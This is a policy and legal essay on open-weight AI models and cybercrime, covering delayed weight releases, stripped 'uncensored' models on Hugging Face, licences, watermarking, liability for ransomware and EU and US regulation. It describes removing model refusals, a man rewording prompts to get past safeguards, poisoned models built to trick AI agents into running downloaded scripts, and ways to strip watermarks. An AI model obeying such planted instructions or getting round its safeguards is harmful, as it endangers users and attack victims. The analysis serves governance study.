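In mid-August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. The company had good reason to be careful, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, more than double the 24.4% of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for a workstation, but the developer of a small model could delay its weights in the same way.

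The journalists Baptista and Chen describe three safeguards: a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the downloaded weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, customers could already use the model through Z.ai's subscriptions and paid service. The two-week delay therefore seems to have mainly postponed private, unmonitored use. No other open model of comparable skill was available, so the delay did postpone something new. In July, American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3, another leading open model, could not run its own code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

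Two weeks is long enough to find a glaring fault in a model, but not to investigate it thoroughly. METR deliberately limited its recommendations to OpenAI, but each could still take up to 14 working days. Z.ai's two-week delay included about ten working days.

How much the delay helps defenders depends on how quickly they install fixes. Suppose fixes for the flaws that security partners find are ready on the first day of the delay. At the invented patching rates used earlier, a large company that halves its number of vulnerable machines every month would have protected about 29% of them by the time the weights came out. A small organisation that takes six months to halve the number would have protected about 6%. The real benefit would be smaller, because finding the flaws and writing the fixes also take time.

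The two-week delay also looks short compared with the lead that closed models already give defenders. AISI estimated that lead at four to seven months for the open models it tested in July, so the delay would lengthen it by roughly 7 to 12%. A longer delay would help more, especially if partners used the time to fix widely used software. Z.ai has offered to help by scanning open-source projects for flaws, but the offer does not depend on withholding weights.

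OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and neither has a planned end date for its restrictions. Z.ai argues that smaller security teams and volunteers need such tools too, and that only a few companies benefit from restricted access. Delaying wider release by a few months, with free access for the maintainers of important software, would meet much of this objection. However, one company would find it hard to maintain the delay if a competitor published an equally good model in the meantime.

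### Stripped models on Hugging Face

Most people get open models from a few hosting sites, of which Hugging Face is the most prominent. Its content policy bans material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as material that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records this wording from May 2026 in its entry *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

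Even so, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were tagged as having their safeguards removed, and many more remain, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The count probably includes several compressed copies of the same model, and it misses stripped models without such tags. It is a good indication of how easy stripped models are to find, but not of how many people use them for crime.

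In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other models stripped of safeguards stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that, according to the uploader, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader's version, with the description "built for offensive cybersecurity", also stayed up. Its creators say that in tests it produced working ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

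People who defend stripped models argue that removing refusals doesn't give a model a criminal purpose. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, the same developer says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Some of it does, since Dombrowski and colleagues needed stripped models to measure the safety gap. Cybersecurity defenders also have trouble with refusals. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during July's intrusion after safeguards prevented American models from helping. GLM-5.2 was not a stripped model, but the episode may have made the company more sympathetic to people who want fewer refusals.

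The opposing view is that someone who removes a code model's refusals knows the result will write malware on request, and that the policy covers material that attempts to generate malicious code as well as material designed for attacks. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, calls the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but thinks mass distribution is a different matter. He also thinks these models could be used defensively, to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that such benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release.

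The policy's wording seems to support those who defend stripped models when the model is a general one and its uploader does not mention attacks. A model whose uploader advertises the ransomware it can write is much harder to defend. Hugging Face could remove models advertised this way without deciding whether every stripped model breaks its rules, so uncertainty about the difficult cases does not explain why it left these models up.

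An uploader can get around a rule based on advertising by changing the model's name and description and republishing the same weights. The rule may still be worth having, because beginners often search by name and a model that nobody may advertise for crime is harder for them to find. A ban on all stripped models would be simpler to enforce but would also affect researchers. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models represent refusal, admits to being "a bit torn" and would like a compromise that lets people customise models without removing every safeguard.

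ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face reserves the right to act on new machine-learning risks case by case, even if a model doesn't clearly fall into a banned category. In 2022, the company blocked access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive forum, before it had a policy for such cases. This flexibility is useful, but it leaves uploaders unable to predict decisions and makes it hard for outsiders to check whether they are consistent.

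Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion. Other people can then see and answer the complaint, but the discussion may also draw attention to the model. GitHub, which hosts source code, has a more detailed procedure for material that both attackers and defenders use. It makes restrictions temporary where it can, contacts the owners where possible, and lets them appeal. Temporary restrictions suit an exploit better than a stripped model, because an exploit becomes less dangerous as people install the fix, while no fix will make a stripped model harmless.

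When one site removes models, users can also move them to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded more than 5,000 models imitating real people to Hugging Face after Civitai, a site for image models, banned them. Hosts would achieve more by acting together, for instance by sharing lists of files they had removed.

### Gated downloads

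Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to log in, accept terms and share contact details before they can download a model's files. Uploaders can approve each request by hand or let the site approve everyone automatically. Automatic approval leaves a record of who asked, but it is unlikely to stop someone who uses a false name and a new email address.

Another limit of gating is that it protects the public only if the person granting access wants to keep some people out. The stripped GLM-5.3 that stayed on Hugging Face is gated in this way, but its publisher decides who gets access and has little reason to be strict.

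Even a developer that screens recipients strictly has to trust everyone who gets a copy of the weights. If each recipient has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 security partners and about 92% with 500 approved researchers. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later.

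Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give the most dangerous weights only to verified users with approved purposes. Judging by the leak calculation, this could work for a few dozen organisations with good security. For thousands of users, it would be safer for the developer to keep the weights on its own machines and let users run the model there.

### "Uncensored" models that infected their users

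People who download models stripped of safeguards from strangers also take a risk. On 26 November 2026, the security company Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found malicious material in five. All five were advertised as free of safeguards. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 2,428 downloads by the next day. The word "victims" is too strong, because Hugging Face counts downloads and one person may download a model several times.

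Two of the models carried a hidden program that let an attacker control a Windows computer, steal passwords and record keystrokes. The other three were meant to trick AI agents into fetching and running a script from the internet. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that opening the files did no harm unless the user also ran a command that the model displayed or had given an agent permission to run commands. The attackers did not add the instruction that activated the hidden program until 26 November, so earlier downloads of those two models contained the program but nothing to start it. The number of infected computers may therefore be far below 2,428.

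Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, while five in the 6,500 stripped models counted in July is about one in 1,300. The second rate is probably a little too high, because the number of stripped models has grown since July. Stripped models still seem much riskier to download than models in general, though a scan detects only the tricks it is designed to detect. Attackers may have chosen this disguise because people who want a model without safeguards already expect to get it from an unknown uploader.

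eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, says that a partner company scans models uploaded to Hugging Face for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading. But ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and common model scanners did not flag these files.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). The site acted much faster than it has with most stripped models, probably because a file that attacks its own users clearly breaks the rules. One copy was still available that day on another host, Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file. Hosts could use such fingerprints to block exact copies of files that another host has removed, but an uploader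 could evade the block by changing a single byte, which gives the file a new fingerprint.

### Licences and who can enforce them

Developers can also forbid harmful uses in a model's licence, but some choose permissive ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a short usage policy in which it essentially asks users to obey the law.

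Open Responsible AI Licences, or OpenRAIL, include a list of forbidden uses. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* promotes them, citing the open code project BigCode as an example. BigCode's licence for its StarCoder models forbids people to generate or spread malware, including ransomware. The licence also requires anyone who passes on a modified version to keep the restrictions.

Meta's terms for its Llama models also forbid malware. Later versions of the terms forbid removing safety measures, so doing this can break the licence even if nobody commits a crime with the resulting model. The MIT licence contains no such rule, so Z.ai could not use it to object to a copy of GLM-5.2 without its safety measures.

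Usually only the developer can enforce these terms, because the licence is an agreement between the developer and the user. A victim, such as a hospital whose files have been encrypted, is not a party to it. The developer would have to find the user, show that the malware came from its model, and persuade a court that it has rights in the weights. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which a computer produces through training. Few companies would sue a criminal who has no money and lives abroad, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone willing to commit extortion.

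Licences have more effect on companies that run open models for paying customers, because these companies have reputations and assets to protect. None of the providers that Ament and colleagues used to run GLM-5.3 blocked their attacks on Firefox. A licence could require such providers to screen requests or close attackers' accounts. The developer could then withdraw permission from any that refused, which it cannot do if it releases the model under the MIT licence.

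Hosts are also well placed to enforce a licence. If Meta complained about a stripped Llama model, Hugging Face could remove it without first deciding whether the model was "designed" to produce malware. This would take much less effort than a lawsuit, but Meta would have to want stripped models removed and look for them. Thousands are still online, which suggests that developers rarely press hosts to remove them.

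Restrictions also burden honest users. A security firm that writes imitation ransomware to test a client's defences may break a licence's ban on malware, even with the client's permission. Its lawyers may prefer a model with an MIT licence, so strict terms that criminals ignore can drive away careful users.

### Watermarks and tracing generated code

If investigators could tell which model had written a piece of malware, developers and police would know much more about misuse. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's output carries and a detector can recognise. In a widely studied method from 2023, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the division changes at every step. It then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. A detector that has the key counts them and calculates

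z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

where T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. Text without a watermark should be about half green. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 4.2, a score that unmarked text would reach only about once in 90,000 passages.

Code is harder to watermark than prose because its syntax often leaves only one sensible next token, and forcing a different one could break the program. Suppose the model has a real choice for only 50 of the 200 tokens and picks green for 65% of those. The other 150 are green half the time by chance. The total is about 107 or 108 green tokens, which gives a z of only about 1.1. Unmarked code would reach that roughly one time in seven. The detector would need about 3,200 tokens, 16 times as many, to reach the same z as it did with the prose, and many malicious scripts are shorter than that.

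An attacker can also damage the watermark by renaming variables or asking another model to rewrite the program. Much malware reaches its victims in compiled form, translated into instructions for the processor. Compiling removes the original tokens, and the watermark with them.

An attacker can usually run an open-weight model without watermarking its output. The step that favours the watermark's chosen "green" tokens normally happens in the software that runs the model, outside the weights, and people who download a model choose that software. Researchers have trained models to produce a watermark without this step, but further training on ordinary text can weaken it, much as further training weakens refusals.

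A watermark that survived all this would identify the model but not the user. A popular open model has so many users that knowing it wrote a piece of malware would hardly narrow the search. A company that hosts a model could give every customer a different watermark, which might help trace malware to the account that produced it. Watermarks are also useful to an employer that wants to know which of its programs a model wrote, because its programmers have little reason to remove them.

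## Who is legally responsible for the harm

In almost every jurisdiction, a criminal who attacks someone with AI-written ransomware is liable for the damage, but is often hard to find or unable to pay. It is much less clear whether victims can recover anything from the people who built, altered or distributed the model. No court appears to have ruled on a developer's liability for harm that someone else caused with its open weights.

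A hypothetical case illustrates each party's legal position. In January 2027, a European firm publishes a small code model for free and sells access to a hosted version. A hobbyist modifies the free model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests and posts the modified copy on a hosting site, where a criminal downloads it. The criminal has the model write ransomware, enters a clinic's network through a flaw in its appointment software, and encrypts the patient records. The clinic closes for ten days and loses €500,000. One patient misses urgent treatment and suffers a lasting injury.

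### What the attacker faces

A criminal who uses ransomware commits the same offences whether a person or a model wrote it. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2023), requires its members to outlaw unauthorised access to computers, damage to data and serious interference with a computer's operation. In England, impairing a computer carries up to ten years in prison, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Computer Misuse Act*. An attack that causes or risks serious damage carries up to 14 years, or life if it seriously endangers human welfare or national security.

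In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, an unemployed 25-year-old, of creating a computer virus with generative AI. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years, though prosecutors had sought a four-year term, according to the blogger Dissent (2024) in *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*. The Japan Times (2024) reports that he used free online tools and told police he wanted to "earn easy money". Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he reworded his requests to get past the tools' safeguards and finished the code in under six hours.

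Police had arrested Hayashi on suspicion of making electronic records that contained unauthorised commands, according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). Making the program was therefore an offence even without a victim like the clinic. The court dealt only with Hayashi, so its decision gives no guidance on whether the companies behind the tools are liable.

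Criminals who carry out ransomware attacks can receive longer sentences. Artem Stryzhak, who worked with two ransomware gangs, faced up to ten years in an American prison, according to the US Department of Justice. He received 70 months in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea* that prosecutors described how an attack by one of the gangs prevented a hospital from admitting new patients during the pandemic. An alleged accomplice has evaded capture.

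Courts can also order attackers to compensate their victims. Greig (2026) reports in *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million* that a member of the Ryuk gang has to pay $1,219,106. But a single Ryuk attack cost one hospital chain $67 million, about 55 times as much. So even if the police catch the attacker, the clinic has good reason to look for someone else to sue.

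### Whether a stripped model is a hacking tool

The hobbyist did not attack the clinic and has never met the criminal. Charging the hobbyist with aiding the attack would be hard because the Budapest Convention limits that offence to people who intend the crime to happen. Prosecutors might instead use laws against supplying hacking tools.

Article 6 of the convention covers people who make, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime, intending it to be used for that purpose. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, this includes placing a program online for others to use. The drafters rejected a rule limited to programs made exclusively for crime, because prosecutors could rarely have proved that a program had no other purpose. They also rejected a rule covering every program, which would have made guilt depend on intent alone. Their compromise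 usually excludes dual-use programs, and Article 6 also exempts tools for authorised security testing.

Countries can opt out of most of Article 6. The United States reserved the right not to apply it to programs made for damaging data or disrupting computers, which would include ransomware. Britain and Germany have their own versions of the offence, but these differ in what they cover and what state of mind they require.

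| Law | What the item must be | State of mind the supplier must have | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | A program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Direct intent that someone use it for such a crime | Each country decides |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article, including programs and data | Intent that someone use it for such a crime, or belief that this is likely | Two years |
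| German Criminal Code, section 202c | A program whose purpose is computer crime | Expecting that someone may use it for such a crime, and accepting this | Two years |

Germany's constitutional court considered the limits of section 202c in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). The complainants included a manager at a security firm and a computer science professor, who feared that the law made their ordinary work a crime. The court found that it did not. Section 202c covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing computer crime, and only if that intention is visible from outside, for instance in the program's design or advertising. A program that is merely suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not covered. (The maximum penalty was then one year, and lexmea's *§ 202c StGB* gives the current two.)

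The professor's position was similar to the hobbyist's. He had put security tools on his website, where strangers could download them, and he knew that some students had misused such tools. He was safe because the tools were dual-use. But the court added that when someone makes a program designed for crime freely available online, it is natural to infer that they accept its criminal use.

In Germany, the hobbyist's guilt would therefore depend mainly on the purpose of the stripped model. A model without refusals can write ransomware, but it can also help a malware analyst with requests that the original refused. A conviction seems unlikely if the hobbyist described the model neutrally. Advertising its ability to write ransomware would be much stronger evidence of a criminal purpose. The hobbyist could also argue that weights are data and not a "computer program", and German courts cannot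 extend a criminal law beyond its wording.

That argument would fail in Britain, where section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act expressly includes data in its definition of "article". The section also covers anyone who supplies an article believing that someone is likely to use it for computer crime. The Crown Prosecution Service says that suspicion is not enough. It tells prosecutors to consider what the article does and whether the supplier posted it openly, as the hobbyist did, or gave it only to vetted security professionals.

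Read literally, "likely" would cover a great many suppliers. If one downloader in 1,000 is a criminal and 3,000 people download the stripped copy, the chance that at least one of them is a criminal is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the original developer's model had a million downloads and only one in every 100,000 downloaders was a criminal, the same calculation would still put the chance of at least one criminal downloader above 99.99%. These rates are invented, but they show why a popular product can't be illegal just because someone will misuse it. Under the guidance, prosecutors therefore also consider whether people widely use the article for lawful purposes and whether its maker built it solely for crime. The first factor clearly favours the developer. Whether it favours the hobbyist depends on who uses stripped models, which nobody has measured well.

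English courts have punished people who supplied attack programs. One teenager built a program that overwhelmed websites with traffic, sold it to others, and was sentenced to 21 months in custody after an appeal. But he also admitted using it to carry out attacks himself, so his case is a weak guide to how courts would treat a hobbyist who gives away a general-purpose model.

Parliament has taken a stricter approach to some other software. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a program for creating child sexual abuse images can go to prison for up to five years. Prosecutors don't have to show that a supplier expected a crime, but suppliers have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the program was. This offence was not yet in force in July 2026. Another section, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers programs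 that make fake intimate images. A similar law for malware would be harder to write, because file encryption has many lawful uses.

### When the host is protected

The host stored the stripped model and delivered it to the criminal, but it may have known nothing about the file. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for information their users store. A host loses this protection if it knows the material is illegal and does not remove it promptly. For damages claims, knowing facts that make the illegality apparent counts as knowing the material is illegal. The Act does not require hosts to search everything they store.

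The Act does not mention model weights, but its protection probably covers them because they are information that a user has stored. The clinic's lawyers would have more trouble showing that the host knew the stripped copy was illegal. A complaint establishes knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A complaint about a neutrally described model would rarely meet that test, since even a German court might have to examine the hobbyist's intentions closely. The illegality would be easier to recognise if the model's page advertised ransomware.

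American hosts have stronger protection from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it usually applies even if the host ignored a complaint. It does not prevent federal prosecution. In 2024, a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to a lawsuit against Apple by users who had lost cryptocurrency to a fraudulent app from its store. If a harmful app counts as information from someone else, a set of weights probably does too, but no court appears to have ruled on weights.

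Both protections are weaker if the host also runs the model and the criminal uses that service. The host's own computers then generate the ransomware, so the claim is no longer only about a file that a user uploaded. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have said that it does not cover what a company's AI system generates. Section 230 would not help the firm or the hobbyist much either, because the clinic would be suing them over something they had made.

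### Negligence and the criminal in between

The firm is unlikely to face criminal charges, since it built the model for ordinary programming and didn't want anyone to attack a clinic. A negligence claim is more plausible. The details vary between countries, but the clinic would generally have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

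Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that publishing the model for free does not excuse the firm. Choi traces the supposed immunity of open-source developers to a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. A gift can benefit the public and still harm someone because its maker was careless. Even without this excuse for the firm, the clinic would still have to show what a careful developer would have done differently.

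A well-known American test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about a barge, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost or burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the firm expects ten attacks like the one on the clinic, costing €5 million in total, and a €300,000 safeguard would prevent one in ten. The safeguard would save €500,000, so a careful firm would pay for it. But if nine in ten of the criminals it stopped simply switched to another model, it would save only €50,000 and would not be worth its cost. The marginal risk of a release can therefore decide whether the firm was careless.

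The firm could hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable, because thousands of stripped models are already online. A better defence would be that the criminal deliberately chose to attack. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime. In 1987, Britain's highest court rejected a claim against the owners of an empty cinema after vandals started a fire there that spread to neighbouring buildings. The owners had not known that vandals were lighting fires.

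Courts make exceptions when the crime is exactly the danger the defendant should have guarded against. In 2003, New Hampshire's supreme court held that an investigator who sold a woman's workplace address to a man who then killed her could owe her a duty of care. The clinic could argue that ransomware is an equally obvious danger of a code model. But the investigator sold one identifiable woman's address to one customer, while the firm published a general tool for everyone.

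A more recent American decision favours the firm. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use their services. The companies had offered the same services to everyone, and failing to stop some users was not enough to make them liable. The case concerned aiding terrorism rather than negligence, but the firm could make a similar argument. Florida is now testing a broader theory. According to The National Law Review, it alleges that through OpenAI's misrepresentations, "mass shooters have been aided and abetted". That claim concerns a hosted service, which OpenAI can monitor, so even a win for Florida would only partly help the clinic.

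The clinic would also have to prove that the firm's model contributed to the attack, which might require evidence from the criminal's computer. The firm could argue that the criminal would have carried out the attack just as easily with another stripped model or with ransomware from a forum. Many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, though they might treat the encrypted records as damaged property. The injured patient would have a more conventional claim.

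### Product liability in the United States

Under product liability, a victim may not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Whether this applies to a model depends largely on whether the model legally counts as a product.

The closest American ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit a mother brought in Florida after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, the court let claims of negligence, failure to warn and a defective product go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* says the court treated the company's language model as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left open whether the chatbot was one.

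McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) may explain the disagreement. They say the court relied on earlier cases in which whether something counted as a product depended on where the harm allegedly came from. An app can therefore be a product for a claim about its design, even if the ideas it expresses are not. In the clinic's case, the harm came from code the model wrote on request, which doesn't fit easily into either category.

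*Garcia* also differs from the clinic's case in more basic ways. The company ran the chatbot itself and could change it at any time, nobody had altered it, and the person who died was a user. The court ruled early in the case, before the mother had to prove her allegations. The ruling therefore shows that an AI company can face a product claim, but it gives little guidance on open weights. In a law review article on harm from AI, Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the limits on product liability.

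A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI developers nationwide. It would also make people who deploy an AI system liable if they misuse it and harm someone. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, according to Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies*. Congress would still have to decide how much liability the developer keeps after someone else modifies its model.

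### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has partly answered the question by expressly including software in its revised Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it could apply to the invented firm's model. For a model first published a few days earlier, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, courts may have to decide whether a copy downloaded in 2027 counts as newly placed on the market.

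The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code that people can freely use, modify and pass on. Putting it in a public repository is not commercial in itself, and software from non-profit organisations is normally exempt. Supply becomes commercial if the developer charges for the software, or requires personal data and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

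Some open-weight models may not qualify as open-source software. Meta's non-commercial licence for Code World Model, for instance, does not let people use the model freely, and Meta's supply of the model could count as commercial if it used downloaders' contact details for marketing. Even a model under a permissive licence may fall outside the exemption, because developers rarely publish their training data and it is unclear what would count as the "source code" of a set of weights.

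The invented firm charges nothing for the download but earns money from its hosted version. The directive does not specify whether that makes the free copy commercial. The preamble to another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, treats free software as commercial if the maker intends to profit from it, for instance by providing a platform through which it sells other services. A court that followed this approach could well decide that the firm's free model advertises its paid one and is therefore commercial. A university that published the same model purely for research would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

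Even if the directive applies, the clinic cannot use it to recover its €500,000. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of data they don't use for work. The injured patient could claim if a defect in the model caused the missed treatment.

The firm would probably blame the hobbyist. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and places it on the market takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities. The original manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. But the hobbyist gave the stripped copy away and probably falls under the open-source exemption. If the firm's argument succeeds, the patient may have no one to hold liable for the model.

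The patient could reply that the original model was already defective because its refusals were so easy to remove. The directive exempts manufacturers from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when they supplied the product, but that would not help the firm because this weakness is well known. The firm could argue instead that the public is not entitled to expect lasting refusals from open weights, because no developer can provide them. The patient could answer that the firm should have offered only the hosted version. No court has had to choose between these positions, and the choice would affect every open-weight developer that sells in Europe.

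### Who should pay

The case for making the developer pay is that it decides whether to publish the model, can test it beforehand, may earn money from the release, and can buy insurance. If the model led to ten attacks like the one on the clinic and had a million downloads, the losses would be €5 per download. A firm with a paid service could spread that cost among its customers, but a small research group would have no one to charge.

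De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, objects that a rule requiring developers to prevent modification would be technically impossible to follow, and that a broad duty of reasonable care would in practice favour closed models. De Gregorio proposes protecting developers from liability if they follow good practice in testing, documentation and release. This would also remove a disincentive to thorough testing, which at present may produce documents that a victim's lawyers can use to show that the developer foresaw the danger.

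Protection of this kind should reward effective safety practices, so it should require worst-case tests and not just a high refusal rate, though small developers might struggle to afford such tests. Many of the best small models come from China, where a European victim might find a judgment hard to enforce. Strict liability could therefore fall mostly on European firms while criminals used Chinese models.

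The hobbyist is easier to blame because they removed the refusals on purpose and shared the result with strangers. But few hobbyists could pay €500,000, and many uploaders are anonymous. Liability might discourage some people from posting models without refusals, but a clinic would rarely receive compensation. It could also discourage researchers who need such models to measure the safety gap, unless the rule distinguished controlled sharing from open posting, as British prosecutors already do.

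Hosts can usually pay more than hobbyists, and removing a popular model affects many potential users at once. Making hosts liable for everything they store would probably lead them to delete a lot of lawful material. Holding them liable only after a clear complaint, as the EU does for illegal material, seems more reasonable. It gives a host a reason to act on a page that advertises ransomware without requiring it to examine millions of files.

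A different argument favours placing liability on the company that sold the clinic its appointment software, because that company can repair the flaw for all its customers and protect them from human attackers as well as from any model. Under the new directive, a missing security update can make software defective, and the supplier remains fully liable to an injured patient even if a criminal also contributed to the harm. Volunteers who maintain free software are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a paid product can be liable for its defects.

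This argument is strongest if the supplier knew about the flaw and did nothing. If the supplier had published a fix months earlier and the clinic had not installed it, much of the responsibility would shift to the clinic, which might also have to compensate patients for failing to protect their records. But a rule like this would leave small clinics with losses they are the least able to prevent.

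Several parties may be partly at fault, and in many countries a victim can then collect the full amount from any one of them, so even a small share of the blame could be expensive for a developer with money. If a court found the criminal 80% responsible for the clinic's loss, the software supplier 15% and the firm 5%, the firm's share would be €25,000. But if the criminal had vanished and the supplier had gone bankrupt, the clinic could demand all €500,000 from the firm.

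## How governments regulate the release of weights

No rule in force in the EU or the United States appears to require the developer of a small code model to test whether it produces malware before publishing the weights. The EU's AI Act applies to such models, but for developers that use an open licence, the main duties concern copyright and disclosure of training data. California and New York regulate only models trained with far more computing power, and the US government has left open models out of its voluntary tests.

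### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so Alibaba and Meta have the same duties as Mistral.

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 27 times the threshold. In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 3 billion of these, so if we assume Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, it would have taken about 5.4 × 10²³ operations,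 more than five times the threshold.

The provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The open-source exemption removes the first two duties. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. Devstral Small 2's Apache 2.0 licence meets that condition, while Code World Model's non-commercial licence does not, although Meta might rely on a separate exclusion for models made purely for research. Exempt providers must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary, but neither duty addresses malware.

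Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and open models are not exempt. Providers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists hacking among the risks that providers should assess. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 30-billion-parameter example reaches 27% of that threshold.

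The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, taking into account its test results and number of users. But the law requires the model's capabilities or impact to match those of the most advanced models. A model that runs on a workstation and hacks as well as the leading models did a year ago would probably not meet that standard, even if it was good enough to help a criminal.

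Under the guidelines, people who modify a model can also become providers if they use more than one third of the computing used to train the original. They then have duties only for the modification. For the 30-billion-parameter example, one third is 9 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $1.9 million at the assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. Researchers removed the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, which buys roughly 10²⁰ operations at the same price, or about 1/9,000 of the threshold in the example. The rule makes sense for companies that substantially retrain a model, but it excludes nearly everyone who removes a model's refusals.

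The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, withdrawal or recall would mean little more than removing it from hosting sites in Europe. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of open-weight models.

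### Thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and making the weights available to others counts as a release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

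New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a very large one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A distilled model like Muse Glimmer might have come close to that threshold. Later amendments brought the law's definitions closer to California's, which have no such clause.

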